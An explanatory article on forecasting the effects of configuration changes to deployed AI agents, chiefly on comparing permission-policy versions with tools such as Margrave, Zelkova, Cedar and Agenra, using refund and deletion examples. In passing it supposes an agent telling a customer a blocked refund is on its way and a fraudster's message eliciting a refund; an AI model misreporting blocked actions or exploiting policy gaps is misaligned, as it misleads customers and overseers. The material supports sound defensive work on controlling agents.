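# Predicting what a configuration change will do to a deployed AI system

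## Configuration changes and the kinds of forecast one can make about them

A deployed AI system consists of a trained model and the text, settings and ordinary software around it. Developers seldom retrain the model, but they often reword an instruction, raise a limit, add a tool or loosen a permission rule. *Configuration* means everything in the system that people can change without retraining the model. A configuration change can affect real customers and payments within minutes, so developers have reason to predict its effects beforehand. How well they can predict them depends on which part of the system they change and what they want to know.

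### The parts of a deployed system

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) describes how this works in the models of Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. The program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one of the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 passes. The weights, the numbers the program uses to compute these probabilities, are set in training and stay fixed afterwards, whatever a developer or customer writes. The same weights produce different output for different text, and because picking a token usually involves some chance, even identical text can lead to different replies.

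Such a model produces only text. To let it act, developers describe *tools* to it, which are functions that other software can run. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes how this works. The model emits a *tool call*, a piece of text that names a tool and the values to run it with. The surrounding program, which many engineers call the *harness*, executes the call and can return the result to the model for the next step. In the most common sense, an *agent* is a model that runs in such a loop until a task is done, though Weber uses the term for any component that turns a prompt into a response and notes that the field has not settled on a meaning. The *system prompt* is the standing text that the model receives before any user's message. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, found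 that five system prompts Anthropic has published for its own models averaged about 3,000 words.

Suppose a shop has a customer-service agent that chats with customers and has three tools, which let it look up an order, issue a refund and pass the conversation to a member of staff. Its system prompt explains the returns policy and asks for a friendly tone. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, uses a similar agent to explain that, without controls, it could pay out refunds above its authorised limit or look up one customer's data while serving another. The shop therefore also has a *permission policy*, a set of written rules that decide whether each action the system proposes may go ahead. One rule allows refunds under $500 unless the order is more than 90 days old. Another allows one refund per task, where a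 task is one customer's conversation. A *gate*, an ordinary program between the agent and the payment system, checks each proposed refund against these rules before it runs.

### What code interprets and what the model interprets

The shop can change six layers of this system without retraining anything.

| Layer | A possible edit | What interprets it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and instruction files | Ask for shorter replies | The model |
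| Sampling and reasoning-effort settings | Lower the effort from high to medium | Code for sampling and length caps; the model for effort |
| Context handling | Drop old messages from long chats | Code selects the text; the model works from what is left |
| Tool list and tool descriptions | Add a tool for store credit | Code runs the tool; the model goes by the description |
| Permission policy | Change the $500 limit | The gate |
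| Gate | Send a new type of action through the check | Code |

The last column matters because code applies a rule the same way every time, while people have to observe how a model responds to a sentence. For example, in Cedar, the language AWS customers use to write permission rules, a rule that forbids an action overrides one that permits it, regardless of their order. Text instructions have no such fixed precedence. In *How Claude remembers your project*, Anthropic warns users of its programming agent, Claude Code, that if two of their written instructions conflict, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. According to Anthropic's guide to permissions for Claude Code, the prompt shapes what Claude tries to do, but the program around it determines what Claude can do.

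Some settings are applied by fixed rules, while others are inputs that the model interprets. Temperature, which controls how readily the program picks a less likely token, is applied by simple arithmetic, but it is being phased out. According to Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, the documentation of a programming library, the newest Claude models and OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 on reject a request that sets it. Google's Gemini silently ignores it, so a developer may keep adjusting it without any effect. Reasoning effort, a level that runs from low to max, has taken over much of temperature's role, and the model receives it as an input. Anthropic's *Effort* calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At lower effort, the model reasons less and makes fewer, terser tool calls. On the small model Claude Haiku 5.5, the lowest level makes a skipped check more likely in long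 agent prompts. A cap on output length, by contrast, is a hard limit that cuts the reply off.

Tool descriptions can make up most of the text a model receives. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, captured the first request that each of 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to its model. In the latest Claude Code request, tool definitions made up 77% of the characters and the system prompt 13%. The test user's sentence made up less than 0.1% of the request in every agent. One Claude Code tool had a description longer than all of the agent's other instructions combined. Anyone who rewords a tool description is therefore editing a prompt, even if the description is in a file that looks like code.

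Some changes to permission rules also change what the model reads. If a Claude Code user forbids a whole tool, the program removes that tool from the model's input, and AWS's gateway likewise hides tools that the policy would always deny. Code interprets the rule exactly, but the model now works from different text and may go about its tasks differently. Some checks are made by a model instead of ordinary code. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in Claude Code's automatic mode, a second model reviews proposed actions in place of the user. That model's decisions are subject to the same kind of uncertainty as other model output.

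These layers change often. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, counted between 1.5 and 18 releases a week for five coding agents. Paixão and colleagues found that 29% of the steps from one release to the next altered the instructions or tool definitions. It is hard to guess how much a change will matter from the effort put into it. Ben Sghaier and colleagues kept the model fixed and ran 35 successive releases of one agent, Qwen Code, on 50 bug-fixing tasks. The share of bugs it fixed did not improve significantly, but later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two configurations of one harness under a tight limit on how much text the model could take in at once. The model completely solved 43 of 169 tasks with one configuration and 72 with the other.

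Changes can also do unforeseen harm. In spring 2026 users complained that Claude Code had become worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of them to the model's weights. The company had lowered the default reasoning effort and added a line to the system prompt to make replies shorter. It had also changed context handling to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive.

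### Four questions about a change

Suppose the shop's manager now makes three edits.

The first concerns the exception in the refund rule, which used to apply to orders more than 90 days old and now applies to them only if the refund is also above $100. This raises the question of *what the system is allowed to do*. A policy's *permitted set* is all the requests it allows, and the manager needs to know which refunds are in only one of the old and new sets (the *policy difference*). The answer depends only on the rules, not on the model, the customers or the agent's habits.

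Next the manager raises the limit on refunds from one per task to two. Each refund must still meet the same conditions on amount and age, but the set of possible *traces* may have changed, where a trace is the sequence of actions the agent takes in a single task. The question here is which traces become possible, including ones nobody had in mind. Edits of this kind are routine. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) cites an open-source app builder whose developers doubled its agent's quota of free messages in a single code change.

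The last edit adds one line to the system prompt: "Keep replies under 100 words." No permission rule has changed, so the permitted set and the possible sequences stay the same. But the agent may change more than the length of its replies. It might leave out the return address, or ask fewer questions before it issues a refund. The manager has to ask *what the system will tend to do*, meaning how often it will do each thing. Anthropic used a very similar line, which limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. The company withdrew the line after four days because, combined with other prompt changes, it had made the agent's code worse.

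For all three edits, one can also ask whether the result is what was wanted. Answering that requires a *specification*, a statement of the desired behaviour that is precise enough to check behaviour against. The manager who lengthened the exception may have meant to be stricter or more generous, and the text of the rule is the same in both cases. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues note that their own enforcement system cannot enforce a requirement that the policy's writers intended but left out.

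Each of these questions needs its own answer. Knowing that a policy allows a $499 refund is not enough to predict how often the agent will issue one, which also depends on the customers, the prompt and the model. The policy may allow refunds on old orders even if none occurred in ten thousand conversations, and the right message, perhaps one that a fraudster wrote for the purpose, might produce one tomorrow. A $500 limit on single requests does not cap the total, since two refunds can each pass and together come to $900. A refund can also be permitted and typical of the agent but still be a mistake, for example if the parcel arrived intact.

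Even the tool list is a poor guide to what an agent is permitted to do. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) defines *tool availability* as what an agent can invoke and *authorization* as what it may do. The only firm link between permission and behaviour is that permissions limit which actions are carried out. As long as every call passes through the permission check, a refund outside the permitted set will not go out, however often the model proposes it, though the model can still tell the customer that the money is on its way.

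### Three grades of answer

Answers also differ in strength, and the strongest is a *proof over all cases*. For permission rules, such a proof usually comes from a *solver*, a program that takes a logical formula and either finds a case that satisfies it or proves that none exists. AWS gives the example of a refund rule that requires the customer to belong to both the gold and platinum tiers. Its analysis translates the rule into a formula and proves that no request can satisfy it, without testing individual customers. If a claimed property fails, the solver returns a *counterexample*, a concrete case in which it fails. This works because Cedar's designers left loops and stored state out of the language, which keeps the formulas manageable. A proof still rests on assumptions, and those in *Agenra* assume that calls run one at a time and that the software that translates between the policy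 and the proved code is correct.

When a proof isn't feasible, an analyst can instead run a *search up to a stated bound*. This is typical for sequences of calls, because their number grows so fast with length. If the refund agent could make 20 different calls at every step, there would be 3.2 million sequences of five calls and about ten trillion of ten. A search might cover every sequence of up to five calls in a simplified model of the shop with three orders. Any violation it finds counts once someone has replayed it on the real tools. If it finds none, the conclusion holds only for sequences of up to five calls in that model. If the real payment system can return an error that the model leaves out, the search has also missed every sequence that begins with that error.

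People can usually forecast a language model's tendencies only as an *estimated rate with an error*, which they get by running the system many times and counting. The *behaviour rate* is how often a behaviour occurs per response in a stated stream of use. If 12 of 400 sampled replies leave out the return deadline, the estimated rate of that omission is 3%. The standard error is the square root of 0.03 × 0.97 / 400, or about 0.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.3% to 4.7%. That interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the 400 conversations came from a quiet week in March, it may be a bad guide to the week before Christmas.

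Rates also change what counts as a failed test. In conventional software, a test that used to pass and now fails is a reliable sign of a fault. A *regression* is something the system did acceptably before a change and does worse after it. Regressions are harder to spot when outputs vary by chance. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, note that a new version can be more accurate overall and still get wrong some cases that the old one got right. Comparing whole configurations is difficult for the same reason. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a test of three commercial harnesses on the same tasks, where scores differed by 0 to 8 points. For all but the largest of those differences, the interval included zero.

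## Comparing two versions of a permission policy

After an edit to a permission rule, a request is *newly allowed* if the new policy allows it and the old one did not, and *newly forbidden* if the old policy allowed it and the new one does not. These two sets of requests make up the *policy difference*. If both sets are empty, the policies are *equivalent*, even if their texts differ. If there are only newly allowed requests, the new policy is more permissive, and if there are only newly forbidden requests, it is less permissive. If there are both, the policies are *incomparable*, meaning that each allows something the other refuses.

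These definitions assume that each rule's decision depends only on the current request. A limit of one refund per task doesn't meet this assumption, because whether it allows a refund also depends on earlier calls.

### A refund rule worked by hand

Suppose the shop's rule allows refunds of up to $200 unless the item is final-sale. The manager changes the exception so that it applies only when the item is final-sale and the refund exceeds $50. The new rule is more permissive because it allows refunds of up to $50 on final-sale items, although the added condition can make it look stricter.

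Take whole-dollar amounts from 1 to 300 and two kinds of item, which gives 600 possible requests.

| Item | Amount | Old rule | New rule | Number of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $1–200 | Allows | Allows | 200 |
| Ordinary | $201–300 | Refuses | Refuses | 100 |
| Final-sale | $1–50 | Refuses | Allows | 50 |
| Final-sale | $51–300 | Refuses | Refuses | 250 |

The new version permits 250 requests, up from 200. It newly allows the 50 small refunds on final-sale items and forbids nothing that was allowed before. The added condition loosens the policy, even though it looks stricter, because the exception now covers fewer requests and the rule allows the rest.

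Counting works here because there are only 600 requests. A solver gets the same answer without counting. Let *a* be the amount and let F mean that the item is final-sale:

- old = (a ≤ 200) AND NOT F
- new = (a ≤ 200) AND NOT (F AND a > 50)

To look for newly allowed requests, the solver tries to satisfy "new AND NOT old". Any request the new rule allows is for at most $200, and the old rule refuses such a request only if F is true. If F is true, the new rule allows at most $50. The formula therefore reduces to "F AND a ≤ 50", and the solver can return any request that fits, such as a $30 refund on a final-sale item. That request is a counterexample to the claim that the edit allows nothing new.

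To find newly forbidden requests, the solver looks for a request that satisfies "old AND NOT new". The old rule allows a request only if the amount is at most $200 and the item is not final-sale. The new rule refuses a request only if the amount is above $200 or the item is final-sale, so no request can satisfy both conditions. The solver therefore finds no solution, which proves that no customer loses a refund they could have had before. Neither argument depends on the $300 ceiling, so both conclusions hold for refunds of any size.

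Solvers that combine this kind of logic with rules for numbers, text and other data are called SMT solvers, short for *satisfiability modulo theories*.

### Margrave and decision diagrams

Researchers were computing policy differences before SMT solvers became the usual tool for it. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presented Margrave, a program that compares policies written in XACML, a standard language for access rules. The motivating example is a company that finds sensitive information on its public website. An administrator quickly changes the policy, and someone reloads the page and sees that the information is gone, but nobody knows what else the change did.

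Margrave turns every fact that a policy mentions into a yes-or-no variable, such as "the requester is on the faculty" or "the action is to assign". It puts the variables in a fixed order and builds a *decision diagram*, a branching chart in which each node tests one variable and has one arrow for yes and one for no. Every path ends in permit, deny, or, if no rule covers the request, not applicable. To keep the chart small, Margrave stores any continuation that several branches share only once, and drops any test whose result makes no difference. In a small policy under which faculty can assign grades and students can receive them, a request from someone who is neither reaches "not applicable" after two tests.

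Margrave first builds a diagram for each rule and combines these into one diagram for the whole policy. To compare two policies, it walks down both diagrams at once. At each step it takes whichever variable comes earlier in the fixed order and follows both branches. If only one diagram tests that variable, Margrave stays in place in the other. When it reaches the end of both, it records the pair of results, for example "not applicable before, permit now". An analyst can also mark some requests as impossible, which adds a fourth result, so there are sixteen possible pairs. The output is a new diagram whose paths each end in one of these pairs.

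Fisler and colleagues tried this on a policy loosely based on the grading rules at Brown University. Students could receive external (final) grades, and faculty could assign and view both internal and external grades. They had told Margrave that nobody is both a student and a faculty member. They then carelessly added teaching assistants with all the rights of faculty. When Margrave compared the two versions, it listed eight kinds of request that had gone from "not applicable" to "permit", one for each combination of action (assigning or viewing), type of grade, and whether the teaching assistant was also a student. Four of the eight involved external grades, which adding assistants should not have affected, so a careful reader of the list would see the mistake.

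A reviewer can find errors by comparing the new policy with the old one, without a written rule such as "students must never assign final grades". The reviewer only has to recognise an unwanted change on seeing it. This is the most useful idea in the paper, since few organisations have a complete list of such rules. After the team corrected the error, the comparison showed only new permissions for assistants on internal grades. The team later let the families of faculty members enrol in courses, and the comparison showed that some of the new permissions involved the faculty role. This revealed a case they had not considered, in which a professor married to another professor could now both assign and receive grades.

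The evidence is limited because the researchers put the errors into a small policy themselves, already knew what to look for, and did not test whether other administrators would spot them. They report that reading the differences revealed most, but not all, of the errors that checks against written properties had found.

The method's speed was less in doubt. The team also analysed the policy of Continue, a working web application for managing academic conferences. The policy needed 50 variables, and Margrave took about two seconds on a 1.5 GHz computer to read it and turn it into a diagram of 1,268 nodes. Comparing two versions in that form took 2 milliseconds. A more obvious encoding, which lists all the combinations of facts that lead to a permit, had produced formulas too large to use.

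Margrave covered only part of XACML, leaving out different data types and complex conditions. It could not reason about numbers, so for the refund rule an analyst would have had to define variables such as "the amount is at most 50" and specify how they relate to each other.

### Zelkova and the check for new access

SMT solvers handle numbers and text directly, and Amazon has used them on a very large scale to analyse permission policies. AWS customers write these policies to determine who can read a file or start a server. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes Zelkova, the tool that analyses them. Zelkova represents a request as variables for the person or program making it, the action, the resource and any conditions, such as a network address. It translates the policy into one formula, which is true when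 at least one "allow" statement matches the request and no "deny" statement does.

One example in the Zelkova paper compares two policies for a university course. Under policy X, students can read the exam, and teaching assistants can read the exam and the answers. Under policy Y, everyone can read everything in the course folder, except that students cannot read the answers. Zelkova uses a solver to check whether X implies Y, and it does, since Y allows every request that X allows. Y does not imply X, because Y's only "deny" statement applies to students, so people with no connection to the university can also read the answers.

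AWS policies are harder to compare than the policies Margrave handled because they can contain text with wildcards, such as `cs240/*`, which stands for every file in the folder. Wildcards make the comparison *PSPACE-complete*. A computer can always solve such a problem with a moderate amount of memory, but the time needed by every known method can grow exponentially with the size of the policies. Backes and colleagues found that two leading solvers, Z3 and CVC4, could not determine whether any text matches `ab*b*b*b` but not the slightly different `a*b*b*b`, so they wrote an extension for such cases. Zelkova runs the two solvers and the extension in parallel and takes the first answer.

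Hard cases are rare in practice. Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. If it runs out of time or encounters a feature it cannot handle, it returns "unknown". The version Backes and colleagues described gave only a verdict, such as "more permissive". They listed concrete example requests as future work.

Amazon later used this tool to build a check for new access, which it offered to customers. AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* demonstrates the check on a policy that lets users start and stop servers tagged with their own name. The edited version allows the same actions but removes the tag condition, so it fails the check. Companies can run the check automatically on each policy change a developer proposes, before deploying it.

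The comparison can also enforce a fixed rule. A security team writes a *reference policy* that allows everything except one dangerous permission, and the check compares each new policy with it. If a new policy allows anything the reference doesn't, it must grant the dangerous permission. This lets the team write the rule in the same language as the policies.

According to AWS's *Checks for validating policies*, the check is designed to fail a policy when it cannot fully determine whether a statement grants new access. A pass is therefore strong evidence that the edit adds no access, but a failure may be a false alarm. The tool reports the responsible statements one at a time, and the reader must work out which requests each one lets through. It looks only for new access, so an edit that just removes access passes, even if it locks out half the staff.

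### Cedar, a language designed for comparison

Zelkova had to work with an existing language, whereas the designers of Cedar, which customers use to protect their own applications, chose the language's features partly so that a solver could analyse them. As Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Cedar*, the language has no loops or stored state and allows only simple text matching. With these restrictions, the analysis is sound, complete and decidable. *Sound* means that if it reports two policies as equivalent, every request gets the same decision under both. *Complete* means that if it reports a difference, a real request shows it. *Decidable* means that there is a method that always reaches one answer or the other.

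Groups were the hardest part to handle. In Cedar a user can belong to a team, which can belong to a larger team, and no team can contain itself through such a chain. Without this rule, the solver can return a counterexample in which team A is inside team B and B is inside A, which no real system would contain. Stating the rule for all possible teams makes the problem undecidable. Cutler and colleagues noticed that any given policy can refer to only a limited number of users, teams and other objects. Applying the rule to just those is enough, and it keeps the problem decidable.

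A to-do application illustrates the comparison. In the original policy, one rule lets any user create a list and see their own lists, and a separate rule forbids interns to create any. Someone tidies this up by moving the ban into the general rule as an exception, which then covers both creating and seeing lists. The analysis finds a request that only the new version refuses, in which an intern named Aaron asks to see his own lists. It also provides the data behind this counterexample, including Aaron's membership of the interns' team.

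Equivalence checks are therefore useful for edits that should leave permissions unchanged. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a photo-sharing application whose policy lets people view their own photos and any public image. A developer splits this policy into three shorter rules, one of which forbids access to private files. The analysis shows that the new version is less permissive because owners can no longer open their own private photos, a change that the check for new access would have missed.

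An analysis like this can contain mistakes. When Cutler and colleagues published the design, they had proved on paper that the translation into formulas was sound and complete, but the proof had not been checked by a computer. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, supplied machine-checked proofs for five analyses, including equivalence and whether one policy allows everything that another does. She also addressed a gap in the earlier work. A solver's answer describes infinitely many objects, some of which may still break the rule about teams, and Torlak's program turns it into a finite request and set of data that could occur. The proofs took 505 hours of work, compared with 158 for the programs, and writing them exposed subtle bugs. The proofs assume that the solver is correct. AWS runs a separate program in production, written in another language, which engineers test daily against the proved one.

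In 2026 AWS applied Cedar to the tool calls of AI agents. Its example is a rule that allows bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 units, unless the order contains limited-edition products. An edit changes the exception so that it applies only if the order also exceeds 200 units. As with the refund rule, this loosens the policy. An order for 73 limited-edition items, like any such order of 50 to 200 units, used to fail and now goes through. The analysis reports that the two versions are equivalent for refunds and that the new one is more permissive for bulk discounts.

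The quantity and product type in a discount request come from the model's output. The analysis treats them as unknowns that could take any value, so its result covers every request the model might make.

### How hard each comparison is

Checking one request against a policy takes little computation. Comparing two policies is harder because the comparison must cover every possible request. If all the conditions are yes-or-no facts, the comparison is an instance of Boolean satisfiability, an NP-complete problem for which every known method takes exponential time on some inputs. Representing the policies as decision diagrams doesn't avoid this problem, because the diagrams are easy to compare but can be very large.

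| Task | Worst case | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| Decide one request in Cedar | Usually linear in the size of the policy; quadratic with some operations on sets | About 4 to 11 microseconds (median) |
| Compare two Margrave diagrams | The product of their node counts, each of which can be exponential in the number of variables | 2 milliseconds with 50 variables |
| Compare two AWS policies with Zelkova | PSPACE-complete | 99% of questions within 160 milliseconds |
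| Compare two Cedar policy sets | Decidable, and at least as hard as Boolean satisfiability | About 75 milliseconds on average |
| Compare two programs in Datalog | Undecidable | No method works in every case |

Several policy languages, including the widely used Rego, build on the logic language Datalog. Unlike Cedar, Datalog lets users define their own recursive rules. Cutler and colleagues see this added power as both a benefit and a drawback, because no program can decide in every case whether two Datalog programs are equivalent. A team's choice of policy language therefore affects whether it can compare versions later.

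### What the word "exact" covers

AWS says Cedar's analysis can determine "the exact impact of a change". That claim is justified for the requests the analysis models, but much depends on what that model contains.

A proof that two versions of a permission policy are equivalent needs repeating when the *schema* changes. The schema describes the kinds of users, actions and objects in the application. Cutler and colleagues rewrote a policy for a code-hosting site, splitting a rule that covered two actions into two rules with one action each. The analysis proved the versions equivalent. They then added a new action to the schema, in the group "write to a repository". The original rule covered the new action but the rewritten rules did not, so the versions were no longer equivalent, although neither policy had changed.

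The proofs also assume that the application supplies sensible data. According to Cedar's documentation, they apply when no rule or record refers to a nonexistent object and no group contains itself. Margrave's analysts made stronger assumptions, such as that no student is also a member of the faculty. Fisler and colleagues note that software cannot determine whether such assumptions hold, because the organisation decides which roles people may combine. If a university appoints a doctoral student as a lecturer, the analysis no longer applies there.

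The AWS check for new access uses only the policies it is given. According to AWS, it cannot determine whether an account belongs to a particular organisation, so it cannot compare conditions that depend on membership.

An exact verdict can also be uninformative. "More permissive" describes both a policy that allows 50 small refunds and one that allows any refund to anyone. The newly allowed requests may also never occur. If the shop gave only full refunds and its cheapest final-sale item cost $80, the manager's edit would have no practical effect, but the solver would still report it.

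A person must then decide whether the difference is acceptable. Margrave does not treat a change from "deny" to "permit" as worse than the reverse, because some edits are meant to publish information. For the refund rule, the solver can prove that the edit newly allows final-sale refunds of up to $50, but not that the manager meant to allow them.

### Describing a large difference

A single counterexample is often not enough to make that judgement. A reader can quickly guess what went wrong from the request by Aaron the intern, but cannot tell from a $30 refund on a final-sale item that the cut-off is $50. Listing every counterexample may be impossible, because a pattern such as `reports/*` matches infinitely many file names.

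*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) presents a tool that describes the difference instead of sampling it. The tool starts from the same two formulas as the refund calculation. For each, it builds an automaton, a simple machine that accepts exactly the file names in that part of the difference, and converts it into a text pattern. The pattern is exact but often unreadable, and in one example it ran to more than 4,000 characters. A language model then writes a shorter version, and the tool measures what fraction of the names that match either pattern match both. If that fraction is below the user's threshold, the tool shows the exact pattern instead. In the 4,000-character example, the short version matched exactly and had only two parts, one for a musician's MP3 files and one for the lyrics.

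In a test on 546 pairs of AWS policies, each an original and an altered copy, the copy was more permissive in 302 cases, less permissive in 48, incomparable in 44 and equivalent in 126. The solver ran out of time on the remaining 26; comparison is harder in AWS's policy language than in Cedar. The language model's summaries of newly allowed access matched the exact pattern completely in 88% of cases and had no overlap with it in 7%, so the check on its output is necessary. The overlap figures cover only names of up to 100 characters.

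They also tested whether people need such help. Forty-one graduate students and software engineers were asked what had changed between two policies that were worded differently but allowed exactly the same requests. Working from the policy text, only 18 correctly answered that no access had been added, and 16 that none had been removed. With the tool's summaries, 39 and 38 answered correctly. Everyone saw the raw text first, so some of the gain may come from practice, though the researchers estimate that practice alone would have brought no more than 30 people to the right answer. The result qualifies Margrave's promise because, although people can judge a difference once they see it, most of these participants could not work it out by reading the two policies.

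Language models were not good at this either. Vatsa and colleagues gave them a policy and 20 requests, half of which the policy allowed, and asked them to allow or deny each one. The reasoning models got 59% to 68% right, while guessing would get about 50%. Newer models are considerably stronger, so these figures are probably out of date. But someone would still have to check the answers of even a much better model, which is why Vatsa and colleagues used a model to rewrite the result of the analysis, not to produce it.

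### When simpler checks are enough

In a 2022 conference talk, *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, Kaushik, a student who had built a simplified version of Zelkova, argued that its formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary for the problem space". He still encouraged organisations to adopt such tools, but warned that verification is only as strong as its specification, and that checking relative permissiveness makes broad specifications hard to write.

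Testing can be enough to compare two versions of a small policy. The refund rule has 600 modelled requests, and a short program could try them all under both versions in well under a second. A careful tester would need only eight requests, because the decisions can change only at $50 and $200. Trying $50, $51, $200 and $201 on each kind of item would expose the edit.

Simple checks on a policy's text are less reliable. Some AWS customers searched their policies for suspicious patterns, such as a wildcard that makes something public. Backes and colleagues show why this can fail, using two nearly identical policies for a message queue. Both let anyone send a message if it comes from one named source. In one of them, the condition has a prefix that makes it also hold when a request gives no source, so anyone can send a message by leaving the source out. A search for wildcards flags both policies,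 and a search that accepts any condition on the source clears both.

Trying every request also becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. The 50 yes-or-no variables in the conference policy have about 1.1 quadrillion combinations. A program that tried a million a second would need about 36 years to get through them all, while Margrave compared two versions of that policy in 2 milliseconds.

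## Permissions that depend on earlier calls

The comparisons described so far do not cover limits such as one refund per task, because the gate must track what earlier calls have used up. Under such a limit, an edit can change the gate's decision on a request the edit doesn't mention, by changing what earlier calls consume.

### A wider permission that blocks a task

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues designed their policy language, Agenra, for limits of this kind, and their paper opens with a case in which such an edit goes wrong. An agent may delete objects A and B once each. The policy is a list of two *grants*, permissions with a fixed number of uses. The first grant allows one deletion of B, and the second allows one deletion of A. For each request, the gate goes down the list and takes one use from the first matching grant that has any left. This procedure is called *first-fit allocation*.

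Under this policy the agent can delete A and B in either order. Suppose someone widens the B grant to cover "A or B". If the agent deletes A first, the gate uses up the widened grant, which comes first in the list and now matches. When the agent then asks to delete B, only the A grant remains, so the gate refuses. The agent could, however, delete A a second time, which the old policy ruled out.

| Trace | Old policy | After the widening |
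|---|---|---|
| A | Allows | Allows |
| B | Allows | Allows |
| B, then A | Allows | Allows |
| A, then B | Allows | Refuses B |
| A, then A | Refuses the second A | Allows |
| B, then B | Refuses the second B | Refuses the second B |

Comparing single requests reveals no difference between these policies, because both allow a fresh task to begin with either deletion. A trial run that happens to delete B first also succeeds.

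Counting A against the A-only grant and saving the wider one would allow "A, then B", but no rule for choosing a grant at each call works in general. Suppose one grant covers a single use of "A or B" and another a single use of "A or C". The gate can allow "A, then B" by counting A against the second grant, or "A, then C" by counting it against the first. But it must choose a grant for A before the next call arrives, so one of the two tasks will fail whichever grant it chooses.

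Barth and Mitchell (2006), in *Managing Digital Rights using Linear Logic*, found this problem in the licences that digital music players enforce. A player chooses which right to use up as each song starts. They proved that every method of choosing at that point will, for some pair of licences, refuse actions under the more flexible licence that it allows under the stricter one. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues rebuilt an example from that paper. The licence gives one play of song a, b or c, and one date-limited play of song d, and the player uses date-limited rights first. Widening the date-limited right to "a or d" raises the number of possible sequences of up to two plays from 11 to 15, but the player now refuses "a, then d" because playing a uses up the date-limited right.

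Barth and Mitchell proposed two fixes. One is to accept only licences from a well-behaved set, for which a method without this defect exists. The other is to let the player revise its earlier decisions about which right it used. A gate that revised its decisions this way would again allow "A, then B" in the deletion example, but it would still let the agent delete A twice, so Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues kept first-fit allocation and checked the edits instead.

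### Safety and workflow preservation

In the deletion example, the widening does two kinds of damage, and each needs its own check. *Safety* means that a policy admits no forbidden trace, such as deleting A twice. *Workflow preservation* means that the new policy still admits every legitimate trace that the old one admitted, provided the tools return the same results. Checking safety requires someone to specify what is forbidden, while preservation can be checked by comparing the new policy with the old one.

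Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues measured both for several edits to the deletion policy. Their six workflows were deleting only A, deleting only B, and deleting both, in either order and with one call or two.

| Edit | Workflows kept | Forbidden trace now possible |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the B grant to "A or B" | 4 of 6 | A twice |
| Add another A grant at the end | 6 of 6 | A twice |
| Allow two uses of the B grant | 6 of 6 | B twice |
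| Remove the A grant | 1 of 6 | None |
| Swap the order of the two grants | 6 of 6 | None |

Safety and preservation don't imply each other. Removing the A grant is safe but leaves the agent able to do only one of its six jobs. Adding another A grant preserves all six but lets the agent delete A twice. Preservation can also retain old mistakes, because Agenra's certificates require the revised policy to admit every trace the old one admitted, even harmful ones.

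### Certifying traces of every length

Checking preservation by listing traces is slow, and it never finishes if some grants have unlimited uses. Agenra instead uses a *simulation*, a relation that every call maintains between the uses left under the old policy and the uses left under the new one.

Suppose a policy has a grant for one deletion of A, followed by a grant for one deletion of "A or B", and an edit gives the A grant two uses. The grants start with (1, 1) uses under the old policy and (2, 1) under the new one. The proof must show that, at every point in a task, each grant has at least as many uses left under the new policy as under the old.

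The claim holds at the start. Suppose it holds at some later point, and the old policy admits the next call by charging a grant G. Under the new policy G also matches and has a use left, so the new policy admits the call too. It charges either G or some grant E that comes earlier in the list. If it charges G, both counts for G fall by one. If it charges E, the old policy must have skipped E because E was used up. The new count for E cannot fall below zero, so it is still at least as high as the old count, and the new count for G stays the same while the old count falls by one. In both cases the claim still holds after the call, so by induction it holds after every call.

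After one step, the widened deletion policy no longer allows everything the old one does. Once the agent has deleted A, the counts are (1, 0) under the old policy and (0, 1) under the new one, so the old policy still allows it to delete B but the new one does not.

Similar reasoning covers adding grants to the end of the list and swapping neighbouring grants, provided that no call could match both of the swapped grants. For other edits with finite limits, a program proposes a table that pairs old counts with new ones. Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs, then verifies that the table contains the starting pair and that every call the old policy admits leads from one listed pair to another. Lean would reject a faulty table, so mistakes by the program that proposes it do no harm. The proofs hold whatever the model writes in fields that no usage rule inspects, such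 as the body of an email. A failed check doesn't prove that the edit breaks a workflow.

### How well the checks worked

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues tried the method on 51 revisions, including all 24 orderings of a policy with four grants. A separately written program explored every trace and found that 21 preserved all workflows and 30 did not. The checks certified all 21 and none of the 30. Replays on the tools confirmed that each of the 30 lost a workflow. The researchers wrote the revisions themselves, so the result doesn't show how many real maintenance edits would pass. At least two of the certified revisions also still allowed forbidden traces.

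They also checked the real quota increase mentioned earlier, in which the app builder Dyad went from five free messages to ten. The checker certified the change. With two chats to choose from, the old quota allows 63 sequences of messages, counting the empty one, and all 63 are among the 2,047 that the new quota allows. When the team ran Dyad's own quota functions, they found that Dyad refunds the quota if a message fails and restores it after a time window, while the model does neither. The certificate therefore covers only successful messages sent one after another within a single window.

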